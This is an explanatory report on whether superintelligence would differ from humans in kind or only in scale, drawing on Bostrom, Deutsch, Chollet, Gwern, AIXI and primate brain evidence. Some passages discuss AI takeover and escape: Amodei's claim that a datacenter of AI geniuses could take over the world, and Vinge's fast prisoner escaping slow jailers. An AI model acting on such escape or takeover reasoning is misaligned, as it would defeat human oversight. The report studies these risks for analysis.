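# Would superintelligence differ in kind or only in scale? The evidence on returns to intelligence

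## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means a mind that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word into wide use with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much of the debate since has concerned when an artificial superintelligence might arrive and whether people could control it. A more basic question is how such a mind would differ from a human one. It might think in ways people cannot match at all, or it might do ordinary human thinking faster and in far greater quantity.

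If a company trained an AI about as capable as a good human professional and ran a million copies at a hundred times human speed, each copy would finish a forty-hour working week in 24 minutes. Together, the copies would do a hundred million years of thinking in a calendar year. Among people who accept these numbers, some see a mind greater than any human one, while others see a very large and fast workforce that would clear a backlog very quickly and then get stuck wherever good professionals get stuck.

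The numbers are close to ones that people in the industry use. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, expects "powerful AI" to run as millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together as people would. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But each instance would also be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so his scenario includes better thinking too. The dispute is easier to see if we consider only speed and the number of instances.

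Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind running faster and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, so for at least some minds, speed is no substitute for quality. The example doesn't establish whether the human mind is one of them, because extending it to humans persuades only someone who already thinks that a better mind would stand to us as we stand to dogs.

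### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* puts it. A large company or the whole physics profession outperforms any single person, but both are current systems, so neither qualifies.

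A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. This definition is nearly circular because it leaves "better" undefined. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a more usable version. In her summary, a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster or more skilful at the tasks humans can do.

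Grace compares the three forms using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in about a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, and how much sooner depends on how much their individual search times vary.

Invented figures can illustrate her point. Suppose a search takes ten minutes on average, with times spread evenly between eight and twelve minutes. A searcher who is ten times as fast needs one minute on average. The quickest of ten ordinary searchers takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds on average, so adding nine people saves less than two minutes. If luck matters more, and times are spread evenly between zero and twenty minutes, the quickest of the ten finishes in under two minutes on average. Extra searchers therefore help much more when search times vary widely.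 They also help more if they can divide the ground between them, which Grace allows for.

The speed figure applies only to thinking. If four of the ten minutes are spent waiting for pages to load, the fast searcher takes 4.6 minutes instead of one.

Grace has no figure for quality, and nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. But a searcher with a better mind might work out the fact from things it already knew, without searching, or find an answer to a question that the others could not have understood.

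Grace gives three reasons to expect less from adding minds than from speeding one up. The task has to break into parts that different workers can do at the same time, the workers lose time communicating, and no member of the group is as fast as the sped-up individual. She infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but she notes that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. She also observes that large organisations are slow compared with their own members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, whereas the company applied its collective intelligence months or years earlier, when it decided on staffing and procedures.

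In this report, one mind differs in kind from a weaker one if it can solve problems that the weaker mind could not solve in any practical amount of time or with any practical number of helpers. The definition needs the word "practical" because a patient person with unlimited paper and time could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer performs, so without a limit on time almost no difference would count as one of kind.

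A simple probability calculation shows how the definition works. If one copy of an AI has a chance *p* of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* copies solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a hundred copies have a 63% chance and a thousand are almost certain to succeed. If *p* is one in a billion, a million copies have a chance of about one in a thousand. A system that solves the same problem on its first attempt has, for practical purposes, a different kind of ability, even though the weaker system's chance was never zero. Real copies would do worse than the formula predicts, because identical systems tend to make the same mistakes and somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

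Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's "direct reach", the tasks it can do now, from its "indirect reach", which also includes whatever it could do after building something better. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but probably have the same indirect reach. If he is right, a fast enough workforce could eventually design a qualitatively smarter mind, and much of the dispute becomes about how long that would take.

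### Three ways to use more machines

A company with a thousand machines instead of one can choose how to use them, and the arguments often overlook this choice. Grace's summary of the advantages of digital minds mentions the relevant features: people could copy such minds at will, the minds could share memories, and they could use many more components than fit inside a skull.

In the simplest form of the workforce, the company could run a thousand separate copies. Each would have its own task and learn about the others' work only through messages, as human colleagues do. This would multiply the amount of work done and allow a thousand attempts at a single hard problem.

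The company could instead let the copies share what they learn. Human organisations have nothing like this, so every surgeon needs years of training, and most of the skill is lost when they retire. If a thousand copies each spent a month learning a different specialism and then pooled the results, the company would have a thousand workers who each knew all thousand specialisms. In Grace's summary, only some forms of AI can share memories, so the copies might not be able to do this.

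Combining many specialisms in one mind, where it worked, might achieve more than adding staff. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that hundreds of discoveries in biology could be made by someone better at connecting what biologists already know. His example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. A mind with many specialisms might have realised this sooner.

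Finally, the company could run one larger model across all the machines. This is the only one of the three arrangements meant to improve quality directly. The company would get one attempt from a better model instead of a thousand parallel attempts, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better it is.

### Three kinds of return

How much better is a question about returns, and the debate tends to run three different returns together.

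*Returns to computing* are the gains in ability that come from more computing power. If training a model with ten times the computing power lets it solve 5% more problems, that 5% gain is the return.

*Returns to reinvestment* are the additional ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Bostrom's formula for this, covered in the next instalment of Grace's notes, *Superintelligence 6*, is that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. As the AI gets better, it can contribute more of the effort, which raises the rate. If the easy improvements run out, recalcitrance rises, which lowers the rate. The formula only relates these quantities and does not predict which effect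 will be larger.

*Returns in outcomes* are what a system achieves in the world when its ability rises. Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning the gain from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little from a cleverer biologist. He guesses that powerful AI would speed up the major discoveries in biology by a factor of ten or more, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. This is a guess by someone who runs an AI company, but it illustrates how much such limits could hold back returns. He expects millions of minds, each better than a Nobel laureate and up to a hundred times faster, to produce roughly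 ten times the progress. He also expects the limits to loosen over time, as intelligence finds ways around them.

We can learn little about one of these returns from evidence about another. A system could need enormous amounts of computing for each small gain in ability, even if each gain changed the outcome of a war. Ability could also rise steeply with computing but achieve very little because there were too few planes. The inputs are easy to confuse too. The forum post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* groups computing, human research labour, general economic resources and an AI's own reinvested effort under "cognitive investment", and then discusses whether the returns diminish, although they might well diminish for one input and not for another.

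"Diminishing" itself covers a wide range. The table shows three patterns, with input and output both set to 1 at the start.

| Input | Linear | Sublinear (square root) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

With linear returns, each further unit of input adds as much as the one before. Returns diminish in the other two columns. A millionfold increase in input gives a thousandfold increase in output under the square root but only a sevenfold increase under the logarithm, which is strictly speaking also sublinear. Output in both columns keeps rising without limit, whereas some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, once a player never loses to anyone, more intelligence cannot improve the play. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has conjectured that intelligence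 in general has a bound of this sort.

The pattern also depends on the yardstick, and the Elo rating is the best illustration. Arpad Elo devised it for chess, and AI researchers now use it for many kinds of contest. If player A has rating *R*a and player B has rating *R*b, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*b − *R*a)/400))

When a player rated 2,800 faces one rated 2,400, the exponent is −400/400 = −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games, which is odds of 10 to 1. A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

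Now suppose that a program gains 200 points each time its computing power grows tenfold. In rating points its returns are logarithmic, and somebody plotting them would see a steady climb for exponentially growing expense. But every 200 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 3.2, so a hundred times the computing gives ten times the odds. That is the square-root column. Had each tenfold increase brought 400 points, the odds would have grown in direct proportion to computing, while the rating curve would still have been a logarithm. A claim that intelligence has diminishing returns means very little until its author says what is on the vertical axis. (Models of conflict use an exponent for the same purpose, to turn a ratio of resources into odds of winning.)

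### Why the answer matters

Amodei thinks that his country of geniuses, if it chose to, would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. Its opponents would begin with nearly all of the world's land, factories, soldiers and power stations, so the risk depends on how much material advantage a given advantage in thinking can make up for. If each further gain in thinking ability makes up for much less than the one before, people who hold far more resources could withstand an AI that was cleverer than any of them. If the AI could solve problems that its opponents could not solve with any number of helpers, their larger numbers might matter very little.

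A finding that the difference is only one of scale would not by itself be reassuring. Vinge's argument that people could not confine a superhuman mind relied on the *weak* kind. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

Still, the two cases would call for different defences. If a superintelligence differed only in scale, its advantages would be speed and numbers, which both depend on computing power that people can count and ration. Defenders could also run their own AI copies against a hostile AI workforce and, given time, check its plans, since they would be the kind people make. If the superintelligence differed in kind, checking its plans would be the first of these defences to fail.

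## Arguments from theory for and against a difference in kind

A result in computer science seems to rule out a mind whose reasoning people could never follow, however long they worked at it. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. He showed that one such machine, with the right instructions on its tape, can imitate every other machine of the type. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, so a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time.

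### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch applies this result to minds. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

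In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch splits the argument into hardware and software halves. On hardware, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics because their brains have special equipment for it. Deutsch replies that the equipment could only be another computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, he argues, so people could add one to their own brains. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he maintains that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, so describing the mind as a program is more than a metaphor.

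The software half comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch holds that every thinking entity must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. On this view, people are universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

Deutsch's argument depends more on its software half than one might expect. He tells his interviewer that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes and people have hardware of roughly the same range, and the enormous difference between them is in their programs. Universal hardware therefore allows gaps that wide, and a second one could open above us unless guessing and criticising is the last step. Deutsch argues that it is, but two minds could both guess and criticise while one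 made far better guesses. He might count this as a difference in speed, since the worse guesser would eventually reach the same ideas.

Critics of Deutsch object to the word "eventually". One commenter under the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas people have finite memories and cannot wipe and reload their brains. These limits of quantity restrict the theories people can entertain, which amounts to a limit of quality. The essayist Gwern makes a similar reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps work through everything a human civilisation does, but no such ant will ever exist. Even if it did, the understanding would end up in the notebooks rather than in the ant, just as someone who carries out a chess program by hand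 can win a game without learning anything about chess.

Deutsch grants in the interview that some problems would take people longer than the age of the universe, but he argues that whatever makes another mind fast can make ours equally fast. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that this would be easy. Writing and calculators speed up parts of thinking, but nobody has found a way to run a whole human mind faster. If fast artificial minds arrive before fast human ones, people would be at a disadvantage in the meantime, even if they could match that speed in principle.

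### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

A method can solve a problem in principle but take too long in practice. For example, a puzzle might have *n* switches, each either on or off, and a list of rules about which combinations are allowed. The task is to find a combination that satisfies all the rules. The crude method is to try every combination. There are 2^*n* of them, so each extra switch doubles the work.

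A machine that checks a billion combinations a second gets through about 3.2 × 10^16 in a year, enough to try every combination of 54 switches. With 100 switches it would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

A machine a thousand times as fast can handle about ten more switches in a year, for a total of 64, because ten more switches multiply the number of combinations by 2^10, or 1,024. A thousand ordinary machines that divide the combinations between them can also handle 64, and a million can handle 74.

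A better method can do much more. Suppose every rule requires either an odd or an even number of certain switches to be on. The rules then behave like simultaneous equations, and a version of the elimination method taught in school solves them in roughly *n*³ steps for *n* switches. A hundred switches take about a million steps, which the original machine completes in a thousandth of a second. The table also includes two methods that take an intermediate number of steps.

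| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest *n* in a year, at a billion steps per second | Largest *n* at a thousand times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2^*n* | 54 | 64 |
| 2^(*n*/2) | 109 | 129 |
| 2^√*n* | about 3,000 | about 4,200 |
| *n*³ | about 316,000 | about 3.2 million |

More speed or more copies move a mind across a row, while a better idea moves it down a column. The first row is good evidence for those who expect a difference in kind. A million copies that knew only the crude method would get stuck at 74 switches, while one slow mind that thought of elimination could do thousands. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, observes that in practice, too, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, for instance with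 rules of thumb that rule out most of the possibilities.

The sceptic can answer that a better method can be found only if one exists. The elimination method works only because the rules have a special form. With arbitrary rules the puzzle is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found a method for any NP-hard problem whose worst-case running time grows only as a power of *n*, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no amount of insight would let a superintelligence reach the bottom row.

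How far up the table it would have to stay is less certain. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that even the third row is out of reach for the general puzzle. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis. These are unconfirmed, and even a successful refutation could leave large puzzles out of reach.

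The example also partly supports Deutsch. Finding a method and using it are different abilities, and a student can learn in an afternoon a method that took a brilliant mathematician to discover. If a superintelligence explained its ideas, people might follow many of them. This is less reassuring if it is an opponent and keeps its methods secret.

### Whether complexity puts a ceiling on AI

Some writers infer a general limit on what AI can do from results like these. Ramez Naam, a technologist, cites computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but the field is still hard because the computing a calculation needs grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He expects the same of most interesting problems, including the design of better minds.

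Gwern reconstructs this argument as a chain of premises. Most tasks that matter are computationally hard. Agents can solve only small instances of these tasks, so the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals. Solving slightly larger instances brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds all of them doubtful or false.

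The proofs of hardness concern methods that give an exact answer in every case, and people seldom need that. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet solvers have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 cities. For a set of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a carrier that wants to save fuel.

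An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way does well once its owners paint lines on the floor. Gwern gives computer security as another example. The safety of many codes depends on how hard it is to factor enormous numbers, but the US National Security Agency has often not needed to break the mathematics, because it could intercept computers in the post or obtain the keys.

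Gwern also argues that complexity classes ignore "constant factors" such as the quality of the code and the speed of the hardware. With better code and hardware, one agent might handle problems several times larger than another can. This argument works for the bottom row of the table above, where a thousandfold speed-up allows a tenfold increase in size. It is weak for the top row, where doubling the manageable size from 54 switches to 108 would take a speed-up of 2^54, or about 18 million billion. For problems that hard, Gwern's case depends mostly on approximation and on changing the problem.

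The premises about rewards look even worse, because contests turn small margins into large results. Gwern compares the chess engine Komodo, which had an Elo rating of 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, Komodo wins a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Small advantages can also compound over a long series of decisions.

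Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. But as Gwern notes, the AI could produce a successor as intelligent as itself by copying itself, with almost no effort.

Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that such limits apply to brains as much as to machines. To beat us, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve NP-hard problems. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows little beyond the fact that nobody is omnipotent.

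That seems right, but it supports a difference in kind less than it may appear to, because it removes one argument for a low ceiling on intelligence without showing that a mind could rise far above ours. Several of Gwern's advantages, such as faster hardware and easy copying, are also advantages of scale.

### Chollet's bound

François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, conjectures that intelligence has a bound that doesn't depend on how hard problems are. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his earlier paper, asked for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare systems with one another and with humans. In posts of March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes at length on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet says that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum, and that people wrongly picture it as something like height, with no upper limit. He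 compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly spherical, further work changes it very little.

Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post critical of Chollet, that the ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. A guessing game shows why such a ratio could have an optimum. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. Going through the numbers in order takes about 500 questions on average, while halving the range each time takes at most ten. No mind can guarantee finishing in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

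Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the optimum, and he expects machines to have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these through external tools. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary of an earlier essay, in which he argued that human intelligence lies largely in our civilisation and its tools, and that our brains are only one part of the system.

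Someone can accept all of this and still expect a great deal from AI. In 2017, the blog Windows on Theory replied to the earlier essay, arguing that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. Such a population would be both a speed and a collective superintelligence, with no improvement in the conversion ratio.

It is much harder to establish how near people are to the optimum than to establish that one exists. We can calculate the bound in the guessing game because we know all the possibilities in advance, but nobody knows them for biology or politics. The optimum also depends on the problems being solved. Towell invokes the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which, roughly, no method does better than the others when averaged over every possible problem. Human brains may be close to optimal for the situations our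 ancestors lived in and far from optimal elsewhere.

The claim about tools has a more specific weakness. A notebook can store 500 variables, but Towell argues that its owner still has to think about them roughly seven at a time. Those variables form 124,750 pairs, and some patterns don't show up in any pair or small group. His example is the shape of a protein, which depends on how all the parts of a long chain affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers worked for decades on predicting these shapes before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, succeeded.

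Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool, which biologists now use. But if any AI may count as a tool, no result could show that people with tools had fallen behind. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so they compare superintelligence with human experts who have only the technology of 2010. By that standard, people with tools had not matched AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes.

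### Laws that no person could hold

Smith takes Chollet's bound seriously. He had suggested a similar one a year earlier, when he wrote that people may already be near the limit of what anyone can extract from the available data in some fields, partly because of irreducible error. But he thinks Chollet would be wrong if the world contained many "cloud laws", his term for regularities that technology could exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for any person to intuit or pass on to others.

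Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air and plasmas might have structure that isn't chaotic but is too complex to fit in a textbook. He got the idea from language. Researchers spent decades looking for the rules behind human communication and found very little. Large language models then learned to produce fluent text, although nobody can write down the rules they follow.

If they do, adding people and notebooks would not help much. Scientists cooperate by dividing a problem into parts that individuals can understand and then explaining the parts to each other. A regularity that exists only across a million weak influences would be lost as soon as they tried to explain it. A machine that can hold all the influences at once would not need to explain them. Smith stresses that this ability would come from the machine's computer-like memory, and that the machine need not be cleverer than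 a person at anything else. Deutsch could therefore argue that the machine differs from people only in memory. But if no practical number of people could do the same work, the difference would still be one in kind.

Language is an awkward example, though, because people already speak well. Language models have shown that a machine can capture a pattern nobody can state, but not that it can do something nobody can do. Protein shapes are a better example. A reader of Noahpinion also objects that engineers already control many systems whose laws they don't know, using simple devices, such as thermostats, that measure an error and correct it quickly. Where this works, knowing the cloud law would add little. Smith offers his idea as a possibility, and how much of the world it describes is an empirical question.

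Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, uses physics to consider the upper limit on intelligence, comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If reproducing one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could reproduce a million firings a second. That is 10,000 times the neuron's rate, at which a year of thinking would take about 53 minutes.

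Yudkowsky and Soares mean this to show what physics allows with existing hardware, before any improvement in the quality of thought, and not to predict what real machines will do. It doesn't affect the conversion ratio, since Chollet agrees that machines will be faster, but it weakens his claim about tools. A person with a calculator still has to decide at human speed what to calculate and what to make of the answer, and an opponent 10,000 times as fast would keep acting in the meantime.

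Physics also sets upper limits. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. They concede that such limits do little to help predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

### The continuum up to Universal AI

Genewein and colleagues define three points on one scale. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. *ASI*, artificial superintelligence, must, in virtually all fields, outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. *Universal AI*, the end of the scale, is a mathematical ideal that nobody can build.

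The scale is based on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's contributors, published in 2007. It scores an agent by its average success over all computable tasks. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate, each with its own way of giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

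Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the highest possible score would be 0.875. A specialist that got full reward in the simplest environment and none elsewhere would score 0.5. A generalist that got 0.8 of the full reward in each would score 0.7. The measure therefore favours breadth, although a specialist can still score well by mastering a simple environment.

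Hutter's Universal AI, formally named AIXI, is by definition the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. It explores when exploring is likely to increase later reward. No agent has a higher weighted average across all environments, though a specialist may do better in the environments it is suited to.

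This gives Chollet's idea a formal counterpart. Averaged over all computable environments, the prediction method inside AIXI makes the fewest mistakes that any method can make from the same data, so learning from experience has an optimum. But the theory doesn't show that people are close to it. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted.

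Superintelligence could lie far along a continuum of intelligence even if returns to computing diminish severely. AIXI is incomputable, which means that no program can calculate what it would do. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing, but for the brute-force versions, the computing needed for each equal increase in score grows very rapidly.

The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that needs a galaxy of computers can outscore one that runs on a laptop. It cannot be calculated, so nobody has scored a person or a language model with it. It applies to agents that learn throughout their lives, and comparing AIXI with a trained language model would be fair only if AIXI had seen the same training data. The original theory treats the agent as separate from its world, and AIXI's hypotheses do not include agents like itself. More recent work tries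 to fill this gap.

Another difficulty is that the measure averages over all computable worlds, and we care about only one. A task whose shortest description is 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, and useful tasks such as running a hospital have far smaller weights because they take much longer to describe. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions. Theorists often disregard this because translating between languages adds only a fixed length, but that length could decide which of two systems scores higher in a practical comparison.

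Superintelligence could differ in kind even if intelligence is measured by a continuous score, because a gradual increase can cross a threshold. Height is continuous, for example, but there is a minimum height for reaching a given shelf. Genewein and colleagues say that the abilities of real systems may be jagged even if the ideal measure rises smoothly.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

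Many people would object to putting minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can be good at some and very bad at others. To reduce this to one number, someone has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model gives it a very different number. The Legg-Hutter measure weights tasks by their simplicity, but how simple a task is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the weighting is partly arbitrary.

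The two philosophers call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with abilities far above ours in some areas and surprising deficits in others. They think this mixture is much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually everything, because minds with different architectures find different things easy. They also warn against judging a strange mind by its silliest mistakes. For example, researchers have made image-recognition programs misidentify objects by altering photographs in ways people cannot see. Some critics concluded that the programs understood nothing, but later experiments suggested that they were responding consistently to real features of the images that people do not notice.

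The objection weakens the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially more than it weakens Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence. A curve showing exponential growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Bostrom's idea does not need a scale, because a mind that is better than another at every task comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the forecast that an AI will someday be ahead on nearly all tasks.

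Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not one quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* they reply that the same is true of animal intelligence, and humans still outclass chimpanzees. In the other article, they add that a large lead on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. If so, an AI would not have to be better at everything or think thoughts that people never could. It might gain that advantage by finding the flaws in its opponents' software within an hour, when they need a month to find and repair them.

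The particular abilities in which an AI leads would then matter more than its average ability. A machine that was superhuman at predicting protein shapes but poor at noticing deception would be an excellent scientific tool but probably bad at conspiring. Its opponents could also look for unusual weaknesses, since a trick that would fool no person might still work on the machine. They would have to find the trick in time, though, and a fast enough machine might discover and fix the weakness first.

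## What animals and human differences show

Theory doesn't settle how far a mind could surpass ours. The best evidence that one mind can far surpass another is the gap between people and chimpanzees. No practical number of chimpanzees, in any practical amount of time, would build a radio or work out what causes the tides, so people differ from them in kind. Yet the two species are close relatives whose brains share a basic plan. Their last common ancestor lived about 6 million years ago, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

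### Three times the brain

The most obvious difference is size. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* notes that brains in the human lineage roughly tripled over the last few million years. A company can triple the size of a neural network much faster, by buying more machines. If tripling a brain was enough to produce science and industry, tripling an AI that already matched a person might produce something as far beyond us as we are beyond our smaller-brained ancestors.

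Neuron counts make the comparison more exact.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall, and about twice as many in the cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning largely depends. The whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The cortical figures for people come from *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and the other cortical figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers*. Those for the apes are estimates.

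Apart from these numbers, the human brain looks like that of a large primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its mass and the proportion of its neurons in the cortex are what one would expect of a primate brain with 86 billion neurons. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex also has the same layers and mix of cell types as the cortex of other great apes.

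Our brains may have stopped growing because of the demands of childbirth and the need for food, even if further thinking would still have been valuable. Babies with large heads required disadvantageous changes to the mother's pelvis and an earlier birth, and every extra neuron needs energy. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of an AI, and its owners can buy more electricity to run it.

Still, the number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. Elephants have nearly three times as many as people, though almost all of them are in the cerebellum. If only cortical neurons matter, elephants are not a counterexample, because they have fewer of those than chimpanzees. The variation between people is harder to dismiss. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex, and in each the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest.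 That is about the ratio between the average person and the average chimpanzee. Some of the spread may come from counting errors, but nobody thinks that healthy people at the top and bottom of the range differ in intelligence as much as people and apes do.

The brain's proportions also changed. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*. Selection also had six million years to alter the wiring in many ways. A developer who triples the size of a network and changes nothing else reproduces only the easiest of these changes.

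### What culture contributed

No person could build a radio alone either. Someone who grew up without language or teaching would probably struggle to make a decent spear. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its dominance mainly to culture, meaning the skills and knowledge that people learn from each other and add to over generations. He describes European explorers who starved for lack of local knowledge in places where hunter-gatherers lived well.

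In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The children did much better than either ape on tasks about the social world, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Children of that age already have far larger brains than adult chimpanzees, so if size brought a general increase in intelligence, they should have done better on both kinds of task.

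However, the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. An advantage in physical reasoning could appear later, and the experiment cannot show whether growth or schooling would cause it. Children do better than chimpanzees in some later studies of physical reasoning, according to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, and they are quicker to drop a learned solution when a better one is available. Most of these children came from Western countries. Chimpanzees have also turned out to be better at social reasoning than researchers once believed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which they looked towards the place where somebody would wrongly expect to find a hidden object.

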